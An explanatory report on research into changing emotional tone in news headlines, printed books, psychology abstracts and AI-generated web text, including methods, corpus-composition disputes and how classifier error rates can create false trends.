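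Now suppose the true share of angry headlines stays at 5%, but headlines become chattier and the share of other headlines that the classifier wrongly labels as angry rises from 10% to 12%. The classifier then labels 13.4% of all headlines as angry, a larger apparent rise than the real doubling produced. Collecting more headlines would not help, because the extra mistakes all raise the measured share. The simulation could not detect this problem because it kept the model's error rates constant.

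The model can also confuse one emotion with another. If it often mislabels frightening headlines as angry, a year with more frightening news will also seem angrier. The decline in sentiment is therefore more reliable than the increase in any one emotion.

### The move towards clickbait

*The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) also found growing negativity, using a different classifier and including many outlets outside the United States. About 9 million of the headlines, dating from 2000 onwards, came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia. Another 30 million came from News on the Web, a collection of English-language news from 20 countries that begins in 2010.

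To find out whether news headlines had come to resemble clickbait, the researchers compared them with headlines from Upworthy, a website known for that style, and with 2.3 million titles of scientific papers. A traditional headline in the *Guardian* read "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt". A typical Upworthy headline was about a librarian who refused to lend books to a child because of his skin colour, and it ended "That Backfired For Her."

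News headlines moved towards the Upworthy style. They grew by about a quarter of a word each year, and more of them contained verbs, pronouns and question words such as "why". Terse phrases that weren't full sentences, like the one about Shell, made up roughly half of *New York Times* headlines in 2000 but became less common.

Negative headlines became more common and positive ones rarer in both collections. The titles of scientific papers moved the opposite way, which makes it less likely that the classifier was misreading a general change in written English. Negativity also increased across sections of the *New York Times*, such as US news, world news and sport, so that newspaper didn't become more negative just by giving more space to its gloomier sections.

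Both collections have flaws. Some outlets supplied many headlines to News on the Web in one year and none in another, which can create false trends. For example, full-sentence headlines seemed to peak in 2018 and then decline, but they kept becoming more common among outlets that contributed at least 500 headlines every year. The Australian headlines may have come from web addresses rather than the articles.

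Nickl and colleagues found little difference between outlets of higher and lower journalistic quality. They reported that negative headlines increased mainly in right-leaning outlets. This doesn't fit well with Rozado and colleagues' panel of 18 outlets, where sentiment declined only mildly among the right-leaning ones. The two studies cover different years and outlets, so it is unclear whether one side of the press changed more than the other.

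The trend may not extend to other languages. *Characterizing Linguistic Shifts in Croatian News via Diachronic Word Embeddings* (2025) found that positive articles became more common in Croatia, mostly replacing neutral ones. Negative articles became only slightly more common, but the increase was more noticeable in headlines. Neutral headlines also declined in the American study, so news in both countries may have become more emotional in general.

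### Before 2000 and after 2019

The best series that continues past 2019 covers economic news. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a daily sentiment index of articles and editorials from 24 American newspapers, scored mainly with word lists. *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (Rocha, 2026) analysed the index from January 1980 to October 2025 and found no large long-term change in its average.

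The index gives each newspaper one baseline for its ordinary articles and another for its editorials, much as Frimer and colleagues gave each politician a baseline. But the baselines are fixed for the whole period, so they can't correct for changes in a newspaper's topics or style, or in the meanings of words.

Rocha did find that the tone of economic news had become slower to change. Since 2009, positive and negative spells have tended to last longer, and negative spells have increasingly outlasted positive ones. Readers may therefore see longer stretches of negative economic news than they used to, even though the average tone has barely changed.

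The measured change in the tone of general news depends heavily on the starting year. *News Sentiment as Leading Indicators for Recessions* (2018) summarises earlier research that found the *New York Times* was fairly negative from the 1960s to the early 1970s, became more positive through the 1990s and then turned more negative again. If that is right, a study that begins in 2000 starts near a high point and will show a larger decline than one that begins in 1970.

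*(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* (van Binsbergen, Bryzgalova and colleagues, 2024) has the longest series. The researchers measured sentiment from 1850 to 2020 using 193 million pages from 13,000 local American newspapers. They started with a few words that were clearly positive or negative about the economy, such as "boom" and "layoff". A program scored other words by how similar their usage was to these, and the researchers used those word scores to score whole pages.

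The researchers found that coverage had become more negative in every state over the past half-century. Sentiment about subjects other than the economy has also become more negative since 1980. When they removed the part of economic sentiment that moved with this general tone, the remainder had no long-term trend. This may be why Rocha found a stable average for economic news while other studies found that news in general was becoming more negative.

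However, the method scores some words oddly. Its most positive words include "apprehensive", and its most negative include "executrix", an old term for a woman who carries out a will. Newspapers print such words in legal notices, so a change in the number of notices could look like a change in mood. The decline also conflicts with *A Negative Lens*, which found that local front pages became more positive. Twelve front pages are a small sample of the local press, but they may be a cleaner measure of news than whole pages that can include advertisements and notices.

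### Worse events, longer headlines or competition for clicks?

Headlines might have become more negative because the news got worse. The economists Ben Harris and Aaron Sojourner tested this for economic news in Brookings' *Why are Americans so displeased with the economy*, using the San Francisco index. They estimated how the index tracked growth, unemployment, inflation and share prices from 1988 to 2016, then used those relationships to predict sentiment in other years.

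From 2017 to 2023, economic news was on average 0.33 standard deviations more negative than predicted, compared with 0.11 from 1981 to 1987. This is only weak evidence of a change, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. In *Is the economic news becoming more negative* (2024), Harris and Sojourner calculated that the average gap since 2018 was as large as the effect of two extra percentage points of inflation, but found that the gap had closed and slightly reversed in the latest two quarters.

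Economic conditions predicted the tone of economic news reasonably well in most years before 2018, including years when headlines in general were already becoming more negative. No comparable test exists for news about war, crime or politics, so worse events could still explain part of the wider trend.

Longer headlines are a less likely explanation, because Nickl and colleagues found that sentiment didn't seem to depend on a headline's length. Length might still affect the emotion labels, since a longer headline has more room for an emotional word. This could be one reason Rozado and colleagues found fewer neutral headlines.

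Both research teams favour competition for clicks as the explanation. Facebook added its "like" button and Twitter its "retweet" button in 2009, and news organisations began testing alternative headlines on their readers soon afterwards. Nickl and colleagues cite experiments at Upworthy in which negative headlines attracted more clicks. Headlines could become more negative without editors deliberately choosing negativity. In the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, Nickl describes a process of "cultural selection", in which successful styles spread even when the people who copy them don't know why they work.

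Competition for clicks is consistent with the steeper decline after 2010, but neither team compared outlets that depended heavily on clicks with outlets that did not. In *The Increasing Negativity and Emotionality of News Media Headlines*, Rozado suggests that some outlets may also have used emotional headlines to advance political agendas. If van Binsbergen and colleagues are right that local newspapers started becoming more negative around 1980, competition for clicks may have accelerated the trend but can't have started it.

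## What do a century and more of printed books show?

Printed books cover many more years than headlines or comments, and Google has published yearly word counts from millions of them. The counts suggest that authors writing in English used fewer and fewer emotional words for most of the twentieth century, then more again from about 1980. The decline also appears in smaller collections of books with known authors and dates. The rise is less certain, because Google's collection changed over the same years. Both trends concern words for feelings rather than insults, so they can't show whether books became ruder.

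### From word counts to a mood curve

Google released its first set of counts in 2009, from about 5 million books, or roughly 4% of all books ever published. For each year, the files list how often each word and each phrase of up to five words occurs. Copyright prevents Google from listing the titles. The files also leave out rare phrases. American Scientist (2011) estimated that a phrase must appear in print about 1,000 times to have a good chance of being included. A second edition followed in 2012, with 8 million books, and a third in 2020, with books published up to 2019.

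Researchers who use these files see only counts, not sentences, so most of them rely on word lists. Acerbi, Lampos and colleagues (2013), in *The Expression of Emotions in 20th Century Books*, used six lists, including 224 words for joy, 115 for sadness and 92 for fear. They counted each word in each year from 1900 to 2000, then divided by the number of times "the" occurred in that year. Google scanned more books from some years than from others, and "the" makes up a fairly steady 5–6% of English text, so its count indicates how much text there is. Averaging over a list gives a mood score:

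**Mood score = average, over the words on the list, of (uses of the word ÷ uses of "the")**

The last step converts each mood score to a z-score, which is its distance from the century's average in standard deviations:

**z-score = (year's mood score − century's average) ÷ century's standard deviation**

Suppose that in 1925 the average joy word occurs 75 times for every million uses of "the". If the century's average is 65 and the standard deviation is 5, the z-score for joy is +2. If sadness words have a z-score of +0.5 in the same year, joy minus sadness is +1.5, so 1925 counts as a happy year.

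A difference of zero means that joy and sadness words were each equally far above or below their own average, not that they were equally common. Z-scores also hide the size of a change. A mood score that varied only between 64 and 66 could produce as dramatic a curve as one that varied between 30 and 100.

### Happy decades, sad decades and a long decline

Using this measure, Acerbi and colleagues found happy peaks in the 1920s and the 1960s and a sad peak around the Second World War. Another sad period began in the 1970s, and the balance recovered somewhat near the end of the century. They found no clear effect of the First World War.

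Some of these swings may follow the economy. Bentley, Acerbi and colleagues (2014), in *Books Average Previous Decade of Economic Misery*, subtracted joy from sadness to get a "literary misery index". They compared it with American inflation plus unemployment, averaged over the latest eleven years. From 1929 to 2000 the two series had a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match, but the result depended heavily on the word list and the choice of books:

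| Books | Word list | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All English | WordNet Affect (the original lists) | 0.79 |
| American | WordNet Affect | 0.65 |
| All English | Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) | 0.55 |
| British | WordNet Affect | 0.46 |
| All English | Happiness ratings by Dodds and colleagues | 0.31 |
| Fiction | WordNet Affect | Not statistically significant |

The three figures for all English books come from the same texts, so the differences between them are due to the tools. Oddly, fiction had no significant link with the economy, though one might expect an author's mood to show most there. The literary index also rises and falls in waves of about 42 years. The period from 1929 to 2000 contains fewer than two of these waves, so chance could explain much of the match with the economy.

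Apart from the swings, Acerbi and colleagues found that emotion words generally became rarer through the century, compared with a random sample of other words. The exception was fear words, which became more common from the 1970s. The researchers took their word lists from present-day English, and some words have changed their emotional meaning since 1900. But they argued that modern lists should capture more of the emotion words in recent books than in older ones, and so could not have produced a decline.

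From about 1960, emotion words became more common in American books relative to British ones, and by about 1980 American books were more emotional. The two countries' books also diverged in how often they used function words such as "and" and "about", but not in how often they used random words or the names of large cities, so the difference in emotion words seems to be part of a broader divergence in style.

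### One copy of each book

*Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compares Google's collection to a library with one copy of every book. A novel with a million readers has no more weight than an equally long monograph with fifty. The name "Frodo" first appears in the fiction counts in the mid-1950s and then becomes rarer, apart from a few spikes, even though *The Lord of the Rings* continued to gain readers. The counts therefore measure what authors and publishers produced, and are weak evidence of what people read.

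One prolific author can visibly affect word frequencies in a collection of books. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and "Lanny" was more common than "Hitler" in the Google Books fiction collection for most of the Second World War.

A bigger problem for mood studies is that scientific text took up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. Pechenick and colleagues compared word use across decades and found large increases in parentheses, "data", "model", "percent" and other marks of academic writing. "Figure", capitalized as in the label of a scientific diagram, overtook "figure" in the 1960s. Chemistry papers contain few words for joy or grief, so a rising share of such papers would lower the average frequency of emotion words even if other books used them as often as before.

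Acerbi and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They repeated their analysis on a set that Google labelled as fiction and found a similar decline. But Pechenick and colleagues showed that the 2009 fiction set was full of medical literature. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, some of its largest increases were in words such as "patients", "drug" and "therapy", so the check could not rule out the effect of scientific writing. Of the four English sets they examined, only the 2012 fiction set was largely free of the problem.

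Morin and Acerbi (2016), in *Birth of the cool*, used that cleaner set, with about 308,000 volumes from 1900 to 2000. They also assembled two small collections with known authors and dates. One had 200 books by 22 popular British writers, published between 1696 and 1923. The other had 437 books from the free online library Project Gutenberg, dating from 1725 to 1943. To avoid choosing books by taste, they included every suitable author whose name began with L or R.

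The decline appeared in all three collections. In the two small ones, emotion words made up about 4% of the text on average, and that share fell by about 0.7 percentage points per century, compared with about 0.4 in Google's fiction. The writers' age, sex and vocabulary size didn't explain the trend. Nine of the eleven writers with the longest and most productive careers also wrote less emotionally over time. This is strong evidence that individual writers changed, which Google's anonymous counts can't provide.

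Nearly all of the decline came from positive words. Negative words stayed about level in Google's fiction and showed little or no decline in the small collections. Subtracting negative words from positive ones would therefore make fiction look darker, mainly because novelists used fewer cheerful words rather than because they expressed more anger or misery. Morin and Acerbi tentatively suggest that fiction was returning to normal after the unusually effusive Romantic period.

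### The turn after 1980

In *The rise and fall of rationality in language*, Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues (2021) extended the record to 2019 and found that the decline had reversed. They tracked each of the 5,000 most common words in English and in Spanish from 1850. They used principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns shared by many series, instead of starting with a list of emotions.

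The strongest pattern was a steady shift from old-fashioned words such as "carriage" to newer ones such as "cola". The second strongest was a long, slow fall followed by a sharp rise in recent decades. The words that rose most included "angry", "imagine", "mother", "comfortable" and "crying". The words "secretary", "report", "council", "committee" and "jurisdiction" were at the opposite end.

A separate analysis, which used ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each word is, found that both positive and negative language declined until around 1980 and then increased, with the increase accelerating around 2007 in many languages. Books therefore seem to have become more emotional since 1980. In headlines, by contrast, negative wording increased while positive wording declined.

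Acerbi and colleagues had found that most kinds of emotion word were still declining in the 1980s and 1990s, so the two studies disagree about those decades. They used different word lists and different editions of Google's counts. The difference in editions probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Scheffer and colleagues found the same general pattern with the 2009 edition too.

#### How much of the turn comes from Google's choice of books?

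Scheffer and colleagues estimate that fiction made up about 5% of Google's English text until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. Novels contain more emotional language than most other books, so this change alone would raise the average level of emotional language from about the time the reversal began. A growing share of science before the 1970s and a growing share of fiction afterwards would make that average fall and then rise, even if no author changed style.

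The researchers therefore analysed fiction separately from the rest, using lists of "intuition" words, such as "believe", "feel", "soul" and "bitter", and "rationality" words, such as "data", "method" and "analysis". The trends for each list were very similar in fiction and in the remaining books. But the recent surge in emotional and intuitive words was smaller once they removed the fiction, so the changing mix of fiction and nonfiction explains some of it. Some novels remained in the "nonfiction" because Google doesn't label them all as fiction.

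They then looked for the same trend in the *New York Times*, which doesn't depend on Google's choices. Since 1850, the balance between intuition and rationality words in the newspaper has changed in much the same way as in books, including the recent reversal. This is the best evidence that the turn is partly real. But the check used the intuition and rationality lists, not the ratings of positive and negative words. Many of the intuition words, such as "see", "light", "hard" and "hot", have little to do with emotion. The newspaper's mix of articles may also have changed.

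A change in Google's sources may also explain why words such as "secretary", "report", "committee" and "jurisdiction" became rarer. These words are typical of government documents, which university libraries keep and commercial publishers seldom sell. Scheffer and colleagues mention that, between about 2004 and 2007, Google may have moved from scanning library books to taking files directly from publishers. If so, official prose would have become rarer in the collection even if officials wrote as much of it as before.

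#### A rise on both sides

Research abstracts, the summaries at the head of scientific papers, are a useful comparison because the journals they come from are known. In *Has Psychology Become More Positive?*, Baes, Speagle and Haslam (2022) analysed 829,701 abstracts published in 875 psychology journals between 1970 and 2017. They wanted to find out whether positive psychology, a movement launched around 1998 to study happiness and human strengths, had changed the field's tone.

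Between 1970 and 2017, positive words rose from 1.65% of the text to 2.44%, an increase of 48%, and negative words rose from 1.61% to 2.27%, an increase of 41%. The ratio of positive to negative words therefore changed only slightly, from 1.02 to 1.07. Someone who counted only the positive words would have concluded that the movement had succeeded, or that psychology had become gloomier if they had counted only the negative ones.

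Negative words increased steeply in the 1980s and outnumbered positive ones until the late 1990s, then levelled off while positive words kept rising. The shift towards positivity is therefore clear when measured from 1998, but almost absent when measured from 1970.

Baes and colleagues suggest that psychologists may have begun to study emotion more, or that abstracts may have become more expressive. Word counts can't distinguish between these explanations. But the abstracts do show that emotional language can increase in a sample that contains no books or fiction.

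### A surge of depressive language?

The most disputed finding from Google's counts concerns phrases linked to depression. People with depression are prone to cognitive distortions, which are inaccurate and overly negative ways of thinking, such as treating one setback as a disaster or assuming that everybody sees you as a failure. In July 2021, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues reported in *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades* that phrases associated with such thinking had become much more common in books.

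#### The original finding

A panel of therapy experts chose 241 English phrases of one to five words, and colleagues adapted them for Spanish and German. An earlier study had found that people with depression used the English phrases more often than a random sample did. The new study counted the phrases in more than 14 million books, divided the counts by the number of sentences published each year, and converted the results to z-scores.

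In American books, the phrases became rarer for most of the twentieth century and reached their lowest point in 1978. They then became more common, and by 2019 were almost two standard deviations above nearly every earlier level since 1900. In Spanish books, the rise began in 1984. In German books, the phrases peaked sharply after both world wars, then stayed level for a long time until they rose suddenly in 2007.

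Any list of modern phrases might show some rise. To allow for this, Bollen and colleagues drew 10,000 sets of random phrases from the same files, each with the same mix of phrase lengths as their list. This "null model" showed how far a typical set would move by chance or because of the growing number of recent books. In recent decades the distortion phrases rose well above this baseline in all three languages.

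The study therefore showed that these phrases became more common in Google's files, and that they increased more than random phrases did. It is harder to tell whether authors' thinking had changed, because the phrases are so ordinary. The list includes "I am a" as a sign that people are labelling themselves, but the phrase counts equally in "I am a loser" and "I am a lady". The list also includes "still feels" and "everyone thinks". Novels often contain such phrases because their characters describe themselves and guess at what others think.

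The German peaks are the best evidence that the phrases respond to hardship. A later Dutch study, *Prevalence of Cognitive Distortion Markers in a Suicide Prevention Chat Service*, counted similar phrases in chats with a helpline. Their frequency remained stable throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, which surprised the researchers. People who contact a helpline may be in great distress whatever is happening around them, so the finding doesn't rule out a response in the wider population. But it makes the phrases harder to treat as a measure of how a society is coping.

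#### The objection

Within days, the historian Benjamin Schmidt objected on Twitter that Google had simply taken in different books. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarises the argument. Google scanned older books in libraries and got newer ones through agreements with publishers. The mix changed sharply around 2000, and the share of fiction grew. Publishers also sell many reprints of old books. Schmidt pointed out that "thou", "thy" and "thee" all spiked around 2016, which does not show that people had started to say them again.

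According to Benzon (2021), Schmidt also said that Google had published articles about its 2009 and 2012 editions but seemed to have released the third with almost no documentation. Without documentation, outsiders can't easily work out how the mix of books changed.

In November the same journal published a letter, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021). It reported that words more typical of fiction had tended to rise more in frequency, and that the frequency of the distortion phrases closely followed that of their individual words.

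The first result shows that Google's collection shifted towards the language of novels, which would have made phrases typical of novels more common. This is a good reason to distrust the surge, but a correlation across words doesn't measure how much of the surge the shift explains.

#### The reply

In *Reply to Schmidt et al* (2021), Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues accepted that more fiction would produce more distortion phrases, because the phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English books overall. But they calculated that the growth of fiction would have made the phrases only 16% more common between 1980 and 2019, which they said was much less than the rise they observed.

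The 16% is plausible. When fiction grows from 5% to 35% of the text, the composition formula gives a rise of 14% to 25%, depending on whether the 43% describes a year with little fiction or a lot. But it is hard to judge whether this is "much less" than the observed rise, because the reply gives no percentage for that rise and the original charts are in standard deviations.

The reply argued that the trends for the separate words were bound to match those for the phrases, since nobody can write "completely bad" without writing "completely" and "bad". That is true, but the example is favourable because both words suggest distorted thinking by themselves. The words in "I am a" don't, and a rise in that phrase could simply reflect more first-person writing. The match fits both sides' explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

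The most direct test was to subtract all the counts in Google's fiction set from the English total, and the curve hardly changed. This is strong evidence that books labelled as fiction did not cause most of the English surge, but it does not rule out other changes in the mix of books. As Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged, the remaining books still include some fiction. Within the nonfiction, memoirs and self-help books, which are full of phrases like "I am a", may also have replaced legal and official reports. The reply tested only English, so it did not address the Spanish and German results.

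Bollen and colleagues also said that their null model controlled for changes in the mix of books, but it probably doesn't do this well. They drew the random phrases from all the different phrases in Google's files, most of which are far less common than the ones on their list. A random set will include some phrases typical of novels and others typical of law or chemistry. If fiction's share of the books grows, the phrases typical of novels become more common and the others less common, so the average may barely change while conversational phrases become much more common. A fairer comparison would use phrases that are as common and as typical of fiction as those on the list but unrelated to depression, such as "she opened the" or "he looked at".

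#### What is still unsettled

The timing doesn't consistently support either side. The American rise began in 1978, long before Google made agreements with publishers, although fiction's share was already growing by then. The German jump looks more like a change in the collection, because it came suddenly in 2007, about when Google may have changed its sources. Bollen and colleagues connected it with the financial crisis. That is possible, but American books show no comparable peak during the Great Depression.

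The other study of Google's counts is not independent evidence of the surge. Bollen and Marten Scheffer worked on both studies, which relied mainly on the third edition, so a fault in that edition would affect both results.

A better test would compare books of the same kind. Broadstreet recommends HathiTrust+Bookworm, a tool Schmidt helped build, which lets researchers sort a large library collection by subject and place of publication. Researchers could use it to check whether the phrases also became more common within novels, histories and biographies, each counted separately.

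## Has text written by AI made the web more cheerful?

Language models have written a growing share of the web's text since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On new English-language websites, their text is much more positive than text written by people, so it has probably made those sites more cheerful on average. The size of the effect is uncertain, because people may use AI mostly for kinds of writing that were already cheerful, such as marketing. There is little evidence that AI has made online arguments kinder.

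### Thirty-three months of new websites

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages. They took 33 monthly samples covering August 2022 to May 2025, aiming for 10,000 addresses a month with at most one per site. They kept the longest paragraph of each page and discarded the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English.

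A commercial detector called Pangram then classified the text as AI-generated, AI-assisted or human. By mid-2025, about 35% of new websites were classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from roughly zero before ChatGPT.

The researchers measured sentiment with a classifier trained on tweets, which labels a text negative, neutral or positive. They ran it on only the first 500 characters of each page, or about 80 words, which on a company's website may well be the sales pitch.

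Across all months, AI-generated and AI-assisted text had an average positive score of 0.704, compared with 0.340 for other text. As with toxicity scores, a score twice as high doesn't mean a text is twice as cheerful. The share of positive pages also tended to be higher in months with more AI text (correlation 0.56).

That correlation is weak evidence by itself. AI text became more common over the period, so it would correlate with anything else that rose, whatever the cause. To guard against this, researchers can remove the long-term trend from both series and check whether months with unusually large amounts of AI text were also unusually positive. Dolezal and colleagues don't describe such a check.

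Comparing AI text with human text from the same month is more convincing, because the season, the news and the state of the economy are the same for both. The published averages pool all the months, which weakens the comparison a little because most of the AI text dates from the later months. If human writing was also becoming more cheerful, some of the gap would be due to the date. But timing alone could explain the gap only if the average score of ordinary web text had more than doubled in under three years.

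Detector errors are also unlikely to explain much. The detector flagged almost no pages from before ChatGPT, and it would have flagged many if it often misclassified gushing human prose as AI text, which would make the AI group look too cheerful.

### How much difference does a 35% share make?

The average for all new websites is a mixture of the two groups, so the composition formula applies:

**0.35 × 0.704 + 0.65 × 0.340 = 0.467**

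This is about 37% higher than 0.340, the average for human text alone. New websites could therefore have become noticeably more positive even if people had not changed how they write.

The web as a whole should change more slowly, because many of its pages date from before ChatGPT. Two later studies measured the AI-written share of all pages, old and new, in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found signs of AI authorship in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026, and about 24% of pages in all languages.

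The table applies the sentiment scores from Dolezal and colleagues to each estimate for English:

| Pages | AI share | Average positive score | Increase over human text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New websites, mid-2025 (Dolezal and colleagues) | 35% | 0.467 | 37% |
| All pages, August 2026 (Visokay and colleagues) | 32.8% | 0.459 | 35% |
| All pages, July 2026 (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10% | 0.376 | 11% |

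The estimates in the last two rows differ surprisingly widely, given that both studies used a free version of Pangram and sampled the same archive a month apart. Bestvater and colleagues counted only pages with "significant" signs of AI, while Visokay and colleagues counted AI-edited pages more broadly, left out very short pages and corrected for the detector's mistakes. These choices may explain much of the difference, but AI's effect on the tone of the whole English-language web could be three times as large by one estimate as by the other.

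The figures for new text agree more closely. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI in over a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release. But according to Pew, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and those pages are not a random sample.

New websites may not keep getting more cheerful. Visokay and colleagues cite a finding by the firm Graphite that the AI share of new English-language articles stayed about level from early 2025 to early 2026. Even so, the average for the whole web would keep rising for a while as new pages accumulated.

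Neither of the later studies measured sentiment, so the scores of 0.704 and 0.340 still come from a single study.

### Did AI take over writing that was already cheerful?

The 37% figure is based on the assumption that, without AI, new websites would have scored 0.340 on average. This would be wrong if people had mainly switched to AI for kinds of writing that were already cheerful. Suppose the owner of a dog-walking business used to write cheerful web pages and now has a chatbot write equally cheerful ones. Moving these cheerful pages from the human group to the AI group lowers the human average. The two groups would then have very different scores, even though the web was no more cheerful than before.

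AI text seems to be concentrated where people are selling things. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5% of pages with .com addresses, but on about 6% of pages with .edu or .gov addresses, which mostly belong to American universities and government bodies. It was also more than twice as common on the sites with the fewest important links, such as those of small businesses, as on the most prominent sites. The gap between .com pages and .edu or .gov pages remained large after they allowed for differences in language, page length and links.

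Genre could explain the whole difference in sentiment only if AI wrote a far larger share of marketing pages than of other pages. Suppose that marketing pages score 0.8 and all other pages score 0.25, whoever writes them. AI would have to write about 73% of marketing pages and only 10% of everything else to produce averages of 0.704 for AI pages and 0.340 for the rest. That is a much larger difference than the one between .com and .gov pages, although a .com address is only a rough guide to whether a page is marketing.

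The monthly correlation is more useful here because it shows that the overall share of positive pages rose with the AI share. That would not have happened if AI text had only replaced equally cheerful human text. The correlation suggests that AI text was more cheerful than what people would have written, or that AI made it cheaper to publish extra marketing, unless something else raised both shares.

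#### Comparing the same kind of writing

A fairer test is to have people and AI revise the same text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each of which the student had revised after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the original essays and the same comments to three language models and counted emotional words in the results. The models increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. The students' own revisions typically changed each category by less than 5%.

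AI therefore increased both positive and negative language in the essays, and shifted the balance only modestly towards the positive. If positive words rise by 45% and negative ones by 31%, for example, the ratio of positive to negative words rises by just 11%.

The same study found a clearer difference in reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Among about 9,000 papers that had one review by a person and one by AI, the AI reviews gave scores one point higher on average. Some of this gap may be due to the reviewers, since those who let AI write for them may also be more lenient or less attentive.

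Other results don't show a general move towards cheerfulness. In *CLEAR* (2025), the language model Llama 3.1 rewrote people's arguments, and 46% became noticeably less positive, while 27% became more positive. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier research, reports that studies consistently found AI text more neutral than human text but differed on whether it was more positive. AI-written news contained less fear and anger than human news, while AI-written hotel reviews were more emotional than human ones.

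In 2023, the petition website Change.org offered an AI writing tool to users in the United States, Britain and Canada eleven weeks before offering it in Australia, which created something close to an experiment. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, estimate that AI generated over half of the petitions by people with access to the tool, and that it made the median petition about 50% longer. Positive sentiment rose modestly after the launch, but the researchers did not compare this change with Australia to rule out other causes.

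None of these comparisons shows a gap as wide as that between 0.704 and 0.340, though they use different measures. Genre probably explains some of that gap, so AI has probably made new websites more positive by less than 37%.

### What people expected

Dolezal and colleagues also surveyed 853 American adults about the effects of AI text. About 300 of them answered the question on tone, and 72% agreed that online writing feels "increasingly sanitized and artificially cheerful". The rise in positive pages fits this belief, but respondents also agreed with five other complaints, and the website data supported only one of those:

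| Belief about the effect of AI text | Agreed | Correlation of the matching measure with AI share | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual writing styles are disappearing | 83% | 0.24 | No |
| False information is more common | 75% | −0.19 | No |
| Writing is artificially cheerful | 72% | 0.56 | Yes |
| Articles link less to outside sources | 70% | −0.12 | No |
| The range of ideas is shrinking | 61% | 0.47 | Yes |
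| Text is longer but says less | 61% | −0.02 | No |

Most respondents agreed with every complaint, so the result on cheerfulness is weak evidence that people can sense changes in tone. Their answers also varied with their opinions of AI. Among those who took a side, people with an unfavourable view of AI agreed with 91% of the complaints, compared with 71% for everyone else.

But the unsupported beliefs may still be true. With 33 monthly samples, only a correlation stronger than about 0.34 would be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a small effect. The test for false information was especially limited because the fact-checkers covered only about 250 websites, or seven or eight per month, according to The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*.

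People may also be right about style. In pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that dashes had become about twice as frequent since 2023 and that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled.

### Cheerful websites and hostile discussions

Web text can become more positive without becoming less hostile, because positive pages can replace neutral ones, as positive articles mostly did in the Croatian news. Dolezal and colleagues tested whether positive pages became more common but didn't test whether insults became rarer.

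New cheerful pages can also lower the toxic share of the web without improving any discussion. Suppose nine of the 100 comments on a forum are toxic, and businesses then publish 50 cheerful product pages elsewhere. The toxic share of all the texts falls from 9% to 6%, but the forum's readers still see the same nine toxic comments.

AI text also seems to be rare in places where people argue. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 9 million long comments posted to 51 Reddit forums between 2022 and 2024. The monthly share of AI comments reached 8.5% in a forum for teenagers and 6.3% in one for science questions, but never exceeded 1.3% in the main politics forum.

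In discussion forums, the AI comments expressed less conflict than the human ones, but there were too few of them to make much difference. If 9% of human comments are toxic and non-toxic AI comments make up 1.3% of the total, the overall toxic share is still 8.9%. The true AI share may be higher, because La Cava and colleagues counted only comments that their detector flagged with at least 99% confidence. Lowering that threshold to 95% doubled their overall estimate. AI use may also have grown since 2024.

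Even if AI comments became common, they wouldn't necessarily be polite. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), researchers gave language models samples of real users' tweets and had them reply as those users would. Most of the models tended to write replies more toxic than the user's typical tweet. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine models imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Toxicity scores were among the best ways to tell the imitations from real replies. Better instructions and examples made the imitations harder to detect overall, but toxicity scores became even more important for detecting them on X and Reddit.

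## Can the same tool measure tone fairly across decades?

The same tool can measure tone fairly across decades only if researchers regularly check its scores against human judgement. Otherwise, online text may seem to grow ruder or kinder when its tone hasn't changed, a problem known as instrument drift. Drift has three causes. Words change meaning, so a tool built on recent language may misread older text. People change their minds about what counts as abuse. And the tool's owner may retrain it.

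### How errors turn into a trend

A tool's hit rate is the share of toxic comments that it correctly flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of all other comments that it flags by mistake. Both affect the toxic share that a researcher measures:

**Measured share = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate**

Suppose 5% of comments are toxic in both 2005 and 2025, and a tool catches 70% of them in both years, but its false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 4%, perhaps because people have started using some old insults as compliments.

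| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| True toxic share | 5% | 5% |
| Correctly flagged | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Wrongly flagged | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| Measured toxic share | 5.4% | 7.3% |

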